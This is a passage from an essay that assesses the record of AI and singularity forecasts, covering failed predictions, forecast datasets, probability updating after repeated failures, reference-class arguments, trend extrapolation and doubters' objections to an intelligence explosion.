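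By this test, the airplane is almost worthless as evidence about skeptics, because advocates already know the outcome when they choose the example. The same is true of coffee and jet packs. Alexander added that coffee was a bad example anyway, because kings had feared that coffeehouses would lead to revolution, and meetings in coffeehouses did contribute to the French Revolution. For a fair sample, the inventions or fears would have to be chosen before anyone looked up what became of them.

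## The record of failed forecasts

In a 1950 paper, Alan Turing listed some claims made by people who doubted that machines could think, such as that a machine would never be kind, learn from experience, enjoy strawberries and cream or do anything really new. People seldom gave reasons for these claims, so he supposed that they were generalizing from the machines they knew. Someone who has seen thousands of machines, all of them ugly and each useless for any job but its own, naturally concludes that machines have to be like that. Turing answered that a reliable generalization needs a very large sample. Without one, people may reason like English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that "it is silly to learn French". He thought that many of the limits people had noticed came from how little the machines could store.

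Turing's reply works well against the argument that no machine will ever do something because none has done it yet. But doubters now more often generalize from past forecasts than from past machines. Researchers have been promising human-level AI within a few decades since the 1950s, and many of their dates have passed. Turing's reply doesn't refute this argument, because the people who make forecasts have not changed since then, although machines have changed enormously. Turing added to the record of failed forecasts himself by estimating that machines would fool about 30 percent of judges in his test by the year 2000.

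Some advocates say failed forecasts are irrelevant, and some doubters say they are decisive. Both claims are easier to test than the stories about airplanes and reactors, because researchers can compare dated forecasts with what happened.

### Simon, Minsky and Good

In a 1957 talk, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would write music of real aesthetic value. It took forty years for a computer to beat the champion. Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a useful artificial brain was about twenty years away. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year of an explosive development in science, and in 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994. His date had moved back by about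 fifteen years in eleven years, so he expected a longer wait in 1970 than he had in 1959.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced many AI forecasts to their original sources and found that two of the most famous are weaker examples than they look. One is Simon's 1960 forecast that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. In the same passage, he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face, so he may not have meant human-level AI. The forecast still failed, because machines in 1980 could not do all the work a man can do.

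The forecast attributed to Minsky in 1970 probably doesn't belong on the list of failed forecasts. The magazine *Life* quoted him as saying that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years, which he vehemently denied having said. The article, by Brad Darrach, also misspelled the name of the robot it described, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and suggested that the robot could roam the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later recalled that he had agreed with the computer scientist John McCarthy, who gave a range of four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that range before 1981, so Minsky may have remembered his earlier view as more cautious than it was.

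Lists of failed forecasts also overrepresent bold forecasters. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected adult human-level machine intelligence within twenty years, 32 percent in twenty to fifty years, and 42 percent after more than fifty. No forecast in the last group could have missed its deadline before 2022. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI researchers' methods in 1965. Muehlhauser judged his criticisms largely correct and impressive in hindsight, but was not sure they would have persuaded him at the time.

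Experts have not always said that human-level AI is twenty years away. By the mid-1970s, most AI researchers had learned to be careful. The enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, commercial programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. In 1984, senior researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" to warn their colleagues against promising too much. The forecasts that Muehlhauser examined include only three individual predictions of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992.

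### Ninety-five forecasts with dates

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to study the whole record, not only the famous forecasts. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

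The predicted dates for human-level AI were often fifty years apart. Of the 62 forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, 21 (34 percent) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the forecast, as did 13 of the 33 others (39 percent). Fifteen forecasts had already failed, and the waits they had predicted were spread out similarly. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that they could not distinguish expert forecasts from non-expert ones, or recent forecasts from failed ones.

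The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet recorded whether a forecast was based on "expert authority", not whether the forecaster was an expert. An AI researcher who used a model could be counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on experts could be counted as an expert. Good, Kurzweil and three others appeared in both groups. Grace could find the error only because Armstrong and Sotala had made their data public. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction, and MIRI added a warning to the paper in 2017.

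Armstrong then divided the forecasters by occupation. In his table, "AGI" means people who work specifically on artificial general intelligence, and "AI" means other AI researchers:

| Group | Forecasts 10 to 25 years ahead | Forecasts more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | 54% | 8% |
| AI | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but AGI researchers seem to be much more optimistic than other AI researchers, either because they know more about the problem or because optimists choose to work on it. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does undermine the claim that everyone makes the same guess.

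Sotala pointed out that other evidence still supported the paper's main conclusion. Experts disagreed widely, many past predictions had failed, and psychologists had found that people seldom develop expertise without feedback. Someone who predicts AI in thirty years may never get the kind of feedback that a chess player gets within hours.

The collection is also lopsided. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates, survey results and forecasts about other subjects, and added a few that were missing, which left 65 forecasts. Muehlhauser found that 46 of these came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. People who volunteer a forecast in public also tend to give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys, by roughly a decade according to AI Impacts. This may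 be because people with exciting predictions are more eager to publish them.

The resemblance between failed and recent forecasts suggests that forecasters were not responding much to evidence about how close AI was, like the imaginary skeptic who repeated the same forecast about flight every year. If so, a forecast of "twenty years" is a poor reason either to expect AI in twenty years or to doubt it. The resemblance does not show that the recent forecasts will fail.

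### Forecasting one's own rescue

One popular explanation for the failures is that forecasters want to live forever. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers, and found that each had predicted it for about the time they turned seventy. Kevin Kelly turned her observation into the Maes-Garreau law, named after her and the writer Joel Garreau. It holds that people predict a favorable technology for the latest date within their own lifetime.

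Armstrong and Sotala tested whether people fit their predicted dates to their own lifespans, using 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12 of the predicted dates, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. This test is strict, because someone who expects AI thirty years before dying also expects it to arrive in time to save them. AI Impacts used a looser test, checking whether old forecasters predicted a shorter wait than young ones. The correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero.

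Fear of death may have shaped the forecasts of a few people, possibly including Maes's colleagues. But doubters who explain the whole record this way are relying on a pattern that hardly appears in the data. Even if the explanation were true, it would only mean that the forecasts aren't evidence for a singularity, just as doubts driven by fear aren't evidence against one.

### Predicting an insight

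Armstrong and Sotala also expected poor forecasts because "insight" is much harder to predict than "grind", meaning steady work and spending. People can predict the results of grind fairly well. Video games, for example, usually come out roughly when their makers say they will, even though the work is creative. But nobody knows how long a new idea will take. Many forecasters calculated when computers would match the brain's processing power and assumed that AI would follow, without showing that AI needed no new insights.

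As an example of insight, Armstrong and Sotala chose the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was then 153 years old. They noted that mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will solve a major problem, and took its age as a hint that it was probably not about to be solved. It was proved with AI fourteen years later, in November 2026.

The proof supports Armstrong and Sotala's view that the timing of insights is hard to predict, but it weakens their distinction between insight and grind. If a machine built by spending more on computers can supply the missing idea, then grind can produce insight, and forecasts based on computing power deserve more credence than they did in 2012. One proof is weak evidence for such a general claim, and P versus NP, the other problem they named, is still open. But they chose both problems long before anyone knew how either would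 turn out, so the example is fairer than most stories about surprising inventions.

### Seven empty decades

Even an accurate list of failures doesn't show how much to conclude from them. Take again a person who gives even odds to "within a century" and "never", this time for human-level AI and starting in the 1950s. "Never" gets 50 percent, and each of the next ten decades gets 5 percent. Seven decades pass without such a machine. Those seven possibilities, worth 35 percent, are gone, and the remaining 65 percent has to be scaled up to 100:

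| Empty decades so far | Chance of "never" | Chance of the next decade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 59% | 5.9% |
| 7 | 77% | 7.7% |
| 9 | 91% | 9.1% |

After seven failures, this person should think it much more likely than before that the machine will never come, but should also raise the chance that it comes in the next decade by half. Both changes are correct, though doubters tend to cite only the first and advocates only the second.

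The result feels wrong to most people. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked 61 students about a letter that has an 80 percent chance of being in a desk with eight drawers. If the first seven drawers are empty, the chance that the letter is in the desk has dropped from 80 to 33 percent, while the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10 to 33 percent. Each student answered one question about the whole desk and another about the next drawer, one of which was presented as a story about waiting for a bus. Only 12 students said that the overall chance falls and the immediate chance rises, and none calculated a full set of probabilities correctly.

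Students were asked how likely it was that a letter was in a desk after a search of some drawers had failed to find it. Many kept the original probability. One wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Others kept the chance for each remaining drawer at 10 percent, however many they had already opened. An advocate who says that seventy years of failure change nothing makes the same mistake as the student who stuck to 80 percent.

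Falk and colleagues found that it helped to describe the problem as a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, and a letter that is certainly in one of the ten. This version is mathematically the same, but a third of a new group of 54 students solved it. The AI example can be pictured as a desk with twenty drawers, ten of them locked forever. Once seven unlocked drawers have turned out to be empty, thirteen remain. Ten of those are locked, so the probability of "never" is 10/13, or 77 percent, and the probability that the letter is in the next drawer is 1/13, or 7.7 percent.

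### When the chances were never equal

The next decade's chance rises in this example because the person assigned every decade the same chance in advance and never reconsidered that assignment. Someone who isn't sure how hard the problem is should also treat each failure as a sign that it is hard, which can lower the chance of success in the next attempt.

Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, worked this out for AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard only two things each year: how much effort had gone into AI, and that AGI had not arrived. His starting point was a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace for cases of near-total ignorance. After *n* failures and no successes, the rule gives the next attempt a chance of 1/(*n*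 + 2). If every year counts as an attempt, 65 failures bring the yearly chance down to 1/67, which implies a 20 percent chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036. (Applied to the Riemann hypothesis in 2012, the same rule would have given about an 8 percent chance of a proof within fourteen years.)

Davidson rejected the result for AGI because Laplace's rule gives the first year a 50 percent chance of success, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. He preferred to start at about 1 in 300. In the simplest version of his model, the yearly chance after *n* failed years is then 1/(300 + *n*), so 65 failed years lower it only from 1/300 to 1/365. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then about 4 percent.

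How much the same 65 failures should lower someone's estimate therefore depends on what they expected at the start. Someone who expected success almost at once, as Laplace's rule implies, has to cut the yearly chance by 97 percent. Someone who always thought the problem might take centuries cuts it by less than a fifth. Davidson concluded that the failures so far were not strong evidence against AGI by 2036, and that anyone who put the chance well below 5 percent must have been very pessimistic before the research began. The failures count heavily against Simon's forecasts, which named specific dates, but people who never shared his confidence don't need to lower their estimates as much.

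The answer also depends on what counts as an attempt. When Davidson counted growth in researcher-years instead of calendar years, his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4 to 8 percent. When he counted growth in the computing power used for AI, the estimate was 15 percent. Both quantities were increasing quickly, so he expected unusually many attempts in the years up to 2036. He averaged many versions of the calculation to get 8 percent, with a plausible range from 1 to 18 percent, and stressed how subjective the inputs were. He also left out all evidence about how well AI was working, which was useful as an exercise in 2021 but would be a strange way to estimate the chances in 2026.

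If, as Turing's point about storage suggests, the computers of the 1950s were far too small for human-level AI, the early decades were not real attempts, and their failure is not evidence against later success. In the example with ten decades, suppose that the first five had no chance of success and that each of the last five had a 10 percent chance. After seven decades without success, only two of them were decades in which success was possible. The chance of "never" then rises from 50 to 62.5 percent instead of 77, and the chance of success in the next decade is 12.5 percent.

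An advocate can abuse the argument that early attempts failed for lack of computing power by repeating it after every failure. The argument is much more convincing from someone who stated the requirement in advance. Minsky did not say in 1967 that computers needed to be millions of times more powerful. The roboticist Hans Moravec, however, based his forecasts on the date when computers would match the brain's processing power, so failures before that date do not count against his method.

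### Which past cases count

Forecasts of AI are only one possible reference class, and the choice of class can determine the answer in advance. On LessWrong, a forum devoted to rationality, a user called taw argued for taking the "outside view" of the singularity, which means forecasting from the results of similar cases rather than from the details of this one. He grouped belief in a singularity with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, including failed religious prophecies, and said that this class had a success rate of zero.

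Yudkowsky replied in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* that the evidence for the outside view came from a very different kind of problem. In one experiment, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people who made no such plans expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days early finished one day early, as they said they usually did. In such cases, past results predict better than plans because the new essay is about as similar to the old ones as they are to each other. Yudkowsky compared these cases to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls.

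The singularity has no set of closely similar past cases on which to base a forecast. Robin Hanson, who favors forecasting from past cases, grouped it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Each of these brought much faster growth, with little warning. Extending the pattern, he estimated that the next such change would bring an economy that doubles every week or two. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this kind of argument over comparisons "reference class tennis". He wrote that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the origin of human design, which would make almost any cautious forecast look ridiculous. He preferred to reason about causes, even if that produced only vague predictions.

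Yudkowsky and Hanson had already disagreed about this on a mailing list. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) proposed collecting every prediction of a supposedly unprecedented event and counting how many came true. Yudkowsky objected that a person who invents a class of cases after forming an opinion will invent one that supports it. Hanson answered that people who judge a case by its details are so often wrong that "even a crude outside view is typically a big improvement". In the later debate he added that inside and outside views are ends of a scale, and that he had never tried to stop anyone from offering other arguments.

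Yudkowsky is right that the members of taw's class have little in common besides a grand conclusion. Even a perfect record of failure does not justify a probability of zero. If fifty prophecies of a new world had failed, Laplace's rule would give the next one about a 2 percent chance of coming true. For prophecies that the world will end, every living observer would see a success rate of zero, however dangerous the world was, because nobody would be left to record a success.

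But Hanson is right that a poor reference class can still be useful. An advocate who has no answer to "people have often said this and been wrong" should be less confident, even if the earlier cases were only roughly similar. Reasoning about causes doesn't prevent people from choosing a convenient answer either, because they can select causes as freely as reference classes. *The Outside View isn’t magic* sensibly suggests that players of reference class tennis aim for a model with enough variables and data that nobody needs the outside view any more. Until someone has such a model, it helps to try several classes and compare the answers. If they range from 2 percent to near certainty, the forecast depends mostly on which class is chosen.

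Hanson's own opinions show how little a reference class can settle. His series of past growth spurts makes another one seem natural, yet according to AI Impacts, he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, partly because the AI boom of the time looked like earlier ones. That comparison now looks poor, because the earlier booms did not produce machines that solved famous open problems in mathematics.

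### Scoring the futurists

A forecaster's own past predictions are a more natural reference class than those of every prophet in history. Kurzweil's are the obvious ones to check, because he published long lists of them with dates. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) had volunteers assess the predictions in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The predictions did surprisingly well, but Kurzweil was very poor at assessing their accuracy, and Armstrong and colleagues thought that this cast some doubt on his later predictions. When Armstrong later organized a similar assessment of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, the volunteers judged most of them false.

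The philanthropist Holden Karnofsky had argued that AI could transform the world within the century, and critics told him that long-range forecasts were known to be worthless. In 2022 he responded with a review he had commissioned of old predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He found the results mixed but respectable, and concluded that the record of futurists was "fine". The programmer Dan Luu published a much harsher review the same year. He thought Karnofsky's scoring had been too generous, and when he scored a different set of futurists, most did badly. He put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 percent, whereas Kurzweil had claimed 86 percent.

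Many of the predictions were vague, which is probably why two careful people got such different numbers. The scorer had to decide whether "most people will do this" had come true when some people did. This is a good reason to distrust any single percentage, including Luu's, and especially the scores that forecasters give themselves.

A percentage of correct predictions also means little without some measure of how difficult they were. A forecaster who is right half the time has shown remarkable skill if everyone else considered the events 10 percent likely, but has done worse than everyone else if they considered them 90 percent likely. Neither Karnofsky's respectable average nor Luu's low one can show whether futurists knew more than other people did at the time. Finding out would require comparing their forecasts with other forecasts of the same events.

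Luu's review found that the futurists who did badly tended to rely on sweeping trends and on one technology that would solve everything, while the few who did well knew their subject in detail and took their past mistakes seriously. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* makes a similar complaint about Yudkowsky, arguing that he made a dramatic and apparently overconfident prediction at each stage of his career without obviously learning from it. If that is true, it's a reason not to take his probabilities on trust, but it doesn't weaken arguments of his that a reader can check.

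### Scoring the doubters

Doubters also have a forecasting record, but it is harder to find because people who expect nothing special seldom write down a date. Surveys and forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by asking everyone the same questions.

In 2016 Grace and her colleagues asked 352 AI experts when machines would be able to do various tasks. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the answers in 2023 and called their accuracy "mind-boggling". The experts had predicted about when AI would begin to write high-school history essays. Only one outcome fell outside the ranges they had been 90 percent sure of. They had expected AI to beat people at the video game *Angry Birds* by then, and it had not. But a second survey, in 2022, made Asterisk's reviewer doubt how much of the accuracy was due to skill. The tasks were also closely related, so a lucky guess about the general pace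 of AI would have made the experts look accurate on many questions at once.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran a tournament for experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests). When it checked the short-term questions in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The clearest example was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard by July 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard that month.

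The superforecasters, who were supposed to be best at taking the outside view, missed badly on this question in a period when the past was a poor guide. Anyone who had said 50 percent would have gained on them by a likelihood ratio of about 22 from this question alone. A doubter who cites Simon's chess forecast and leaves out this one is choosing examples by their outcome.

The miss supports faster AI progress without favoring an intelligence explosion. These forecasters were not all doubters, and they were answering questions about test scores. They would have made the same mistake whether an explosion was on its way or AI was just going to improve faster than they thought, without any runaway process, so the likelihood ratio between those two possibilities is close to 1. The miss does help advocates of the singularity indirectly, because machines have to become very good at research before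 they can improve themselves, and that condition now looks likely to be met earlier. It also undermines doubters whose main argument was that progress would be slow. One example of evidence for an explosion itself would be forecasters falling further and further behind as machines took over more of the work of building machines, even after the forecasters had corrected for their earlier caution.

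In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published new forecasts for a much broader milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates are conditional on the milestone arriving this century, so they exclude the possibilities that it arrives after 2100 or never. Someone could therefore agree with either date and still doubt that the milestone will ever arrive.

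Because these forecasters predicted earlier milestones too late, it seems reasonable to move their date for this one forward somewhat, particularly if the panel has not already done so. But it is hard to work out how far to move it from a few tests that AI passed ahead of schedule. A single occupation that is hard to automate would delay this milestone, however many mathematics contests AI had won. Assuming that forecasters are still too slow because they were before is also the same kind of reasoning as assuming that AI researchers are still too optimistic because they were in 1960, which would have badly misled people in 2022.

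## Extending measured growth trends

Extending a measured trend is the usual alternative to trusting a forecaster's opinion. The measurements are often public, and anyone can repeat the calculation. But a trend can be used to date a singularity only if it continues far past the last measurement and the quantity being measured would cause one.

Kurzweil's version of the argument is the law of accelerating returns, which he set out in a 2001 essay. He argues that evolution and technology advance exponentially because each stage builds on the results of the last. He adds that people invest more in a technology as it gets cheaper and better, which raises the exponential growth rate itself. He accepts that any single technology eventually reaches its limits, but argues that another then takes over. He counted five such technologies in computing: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes,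 transistors and integrated circuits.

Four successful handovers are decent evidence that a fifth is possible, but they don't guarantee one. Nordmann complained that chip makers worried about whether nanotechnology could prolong Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, while advocates took it for granted. He also pointed out that the law was partly self-fulfilling, because the industry adopted it as a road map and spent enormous sums to keep up with it. Advocates who expect the same curve in medicine or brain science therefore need to show that something similar drives those fields.

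### Exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped growth

An exponential curve grows in proportion to its size and stays finite. A hyperbolic curve grows in proportion to the square of its size. Each doubling therefore takes half as long as the one before, as in Chalmers's example, and the curve becomes infinite at a finite date. The computer scientist Toby Walsh gives the example of 1/(1 − *t*) in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh 2016). It equals 1 when *t* is 0, 2 when *t* is ½ and 4 when *t* is ¾, and it has no finite value when *t* is 1.

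The curves in this table all start at 1 and double in the first period. The S-curve levels off at a ceiling of 1,000.

| Periods | Exponential | S-curve | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | infinite |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | – |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | – |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | – |

The exponential and the S-curve differ by only 3 percent after five periods, which measurement error could easily hide, but by a factor of a thousand after twenty periods.

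Exponential growth may also be too slow for an explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) calculates that intelligence growing by 2 percent a year would need almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, the same increase would take twenty years. Most models of an intelligence explosion therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which is a much stronger assumption.

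Thorstad's warning example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found a hyperbola that fitted population estimates going back about two thousand years. The curve became infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. The population on that date was a little over 8 billion, because population growth had begun to slow within a decade of the forecast.

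### Milestones on a log-log chart

Kurzweil's best-known chart covers a much longer period, from the early universe to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone occurred, and the vertical axis shows how long the next one took to arrive. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step along an axis multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line, which Kurzweil reads as evidence that evolution and technology belong to one accelerating process.

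Critics replied that Kurzweil had chosen the milestones. Theodore Modis, who had compiled many of the lists Kurzweil used, objected that deciding what counts as a milestone is subjective. He also fitted an S-curve to milestones of this kind and concluded that change was already near its fastest and would slow down. Kurzweil answered that fifteen lists, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and Carl Sagan, all produced much the same line.

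His answer addresses the charge that he picked events to suit himself, but not a bias that all the list makers might share. People know more about recent events and care more about them, so most lists become sparser further back. Suppose someone lists one event from 10 billion years ago, one from a billion, one from 100 million, and so on. Each gap is nine-tenths of the age of the earlier event, so the points form a perfect straight line on a logarithmic chart. Even a careless list would look fairly straight, because a gap can never be longer than the age of the event that begins it. On a chart with ten steps, each a factor of ten, the difference between a gap of 50 percent and one of 90 percent is only a quarter of a step.

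Milestones spaced evenly in time would produce a flat line, but both real acceleration and fading memory would produce a sloped one, so the chart is weak evidence for either. Another problem, which Kevin Kelly noticed, is that the milestones always crowd together at the date when someone draws the chart, because the horizontal axis counts back from the present. A historian in 1900 could have drawn a similar line ending in 1900.

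Nordmann also used milestones, but to argue the opposite. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, airplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, and he thought his own lifetime had brought much less. One of his readers replied with a very long list of later inventions, from modems to MRI scanners. Neither list can settle the matter, because each depends on which inventions its author chose to include. Nordmann's better evidence was that child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80 percent during his grandmother's life, since measuring that doesn't require choosing milestones.

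### Brain-computer links

Nordmann also gave an example of extrapolation that readers can now check. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute directly from the brain, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. The argument was that if progress continued at that rate, such links would be as fast as speech by 2020.

"That rate" is ambiguous, because two measurements fit any kind of curve. Conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, or roughly 7,700 bits a minute at eight bits per letter. Growth by a factor of twenty every four years would have reached conversational speed in about 2013, whereas an increase of 38 bits a minute every four years would have given only about 22 letters a minute by 2020.

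The prediction failed, although the devices improved greatly. In 2021 researchers at Stanford reported that a paralyzed man with electrodes in his brain wrote 90 characters a minute by imagining handwriting. In 2023 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, turned a paralyzed woman's attempts to speak into text at 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. Roughly one word in four was wrong. The speed therefore doubled about every two and a half years from 2006 to 2023, compared with every eleven months from 2002 to 2006. The comparison is rough because the devices worked in different ways.

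Nordmann was right about the date but probably too pessimistic about the obstacle. He thought that the user's intense concentration set a critical limit, and that overcoming it would require knowing much more about how thoughts correspond to brain processes. The later devices largely avoided that problem by decoding signals for attempted hand or mouth movements.

### The first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus took the idea of the first-step fallacy from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had seen researchers mistake early success in machine translation for the start of a continuous path to their goal. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared the fallacy to believing that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward the moon.

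Early AI fits this description well. Chess programs kept improving until they beat the world champion, but that progress didn't lead to general intelligence. Programs that could discuss a table of toy blocks in the early 1970s were never successfully extended to discuss the wider world. Machine translation did eventually work, mostly through methods quite different from the ones Bar-Hillel had criticized.

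Neural networks are a harder case for Dreyfus. The same general approach has advanced from recognizing images to writing software and proving theorems, so its early successes did lead to much further progress. Those successes were still weak evidence at the time, because the early successes of failed approaches had looked similar. A long series of successes is better evidence that the next step will succeed. It is much weaker evidence about a different kind of goal, and a runaway process of machines designing machines may be one.

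### Walsh's objections and Yampolskiy's replies

Walsh expected machines to surpass people within thirty or forty years, but he gave six arguments for doubting that runaway growth in their intelligence would follow. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had published similar arguments a year earlier, and he answered both sets in *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy 2017).

| Objection | Reply |
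|---|---|
| A dog that thinks faster still can't play chess, so speed alone isn't intelligence. | Nobody has run the experiment. With thousands of years of training, a dog might learn. |
| Human intelligence isn't a special tipping point. | It may be, because a person with unlimited time and paper could carry out any computation a computer can. |
| Being good at a task differs from being able to improve that ability. | A machine that is better than people at everything is also better at AI research. |
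| Improvements may shrink until they add up to very little. | Shrinking improvements can still add up without limit. |
| Physics, and perhaps complexity itself, limits every mind. | The limits may be too far away to matter. |
| Some problems remain unsolvable however fast computers become. | A superintelligence doesn't need to solve them. |

The last two objections show that intelligence can't become infinite, and few advocates claim it can. Yampolskiy's reply about shrinking improvements is true but helps advocates much less than it seems to. His example is the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, which grows without limit. But it takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 10⁴³ terms to pass 100, so a process that improved in this way would never stop improving, but would do so too slowly to be called an explosion.

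Walsh called the objection about self-improvement one of the strongest, and Yampolskiy called it probably the strongest. When Walsh wrote, he could say that deep learning had not improved itself and that people had worked hard for every advance in its algorithms. AI now does a growing share of that work, so recent evidence affects this objection more than the others.

### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

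Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He gives five reasons to doubt that self-improvement will then make them orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

He begins with the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He calls a claim extraordinary if its starting probability is low, so the principle follows from Bayes' rule. But he doesn't say how low that probability should be, and the principle won't persuade an advocate who starts with a higher one.

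Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easy fish first. In the 1950s a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Keeping Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 took an eighteenfold increase in research effort. He adds that machines would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than the researcher.

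The usual answer is that machines would supply more research effort as they improved. Thorstad's figures imply that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, with each doubling requiring roughly 14 percent more research effort than the last. If every doubling had also made chip designers more than 14 percent more productive, progress would have sped up even though ideas were getting harder to find. Falling research productivity therefore doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion.

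His third reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can become faster and one-tenth can't, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast. Mining materials, building factories and generating power all take time, and one slow step is enough to delay the rest. This is a strong objection to an explosion that takes days, but a weaker one to the claim that AI will transform the world, since research at ten times the present speed would fit a decade's progress into a year.

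Fourth, physical limits stop most cases of rapid growth. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together produces more heat than a chip can safely handle. Advocates can accept this, because one can't infer from the limits of present chips how much intelligence a better design could get out of the same hardware. Thorstad shows that growth must eventually slow, but not that it will slow before machines are far more intelligent than people.

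Finally, he argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains.

Some of that contrast depends on the choice of scale. Walsh had warned that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and chess ratings are logarithmic. An advantage of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and 800 points means about a hundred to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade is therefore improving linearly by its rating and exponentially by its odds of winning. Thorstad said that nobody had produced a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially and invited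 advocates to do so, which somebody did a year later.

His five reasons support his conclusion that advocates have not justified their assumptions about growth, but not his remark that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", because a claim can lack good support without being false. He had criticized advocates for a similar mistake, treating what is possible as likely.

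### A doubling every 3.6 months

The exponential measure came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its researchers time skilled people on self-contained tasks, mostly in software, then give AI models the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The longest horizon had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks.

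A doubling every 3.6 months is about tenfold growth a year. If that continued, a horizon of 27 hours would reach 270 hours after one year, nearly seven working weeks, and 2,700 hours after two, more than a year of full-time work. With the older doubling time of seven months, it would reach only about 290 hours after two years. The acceleration could be the start of a hyperbola, but a single jump from a better training method would look the same so far. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fitted the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola or a straight line.

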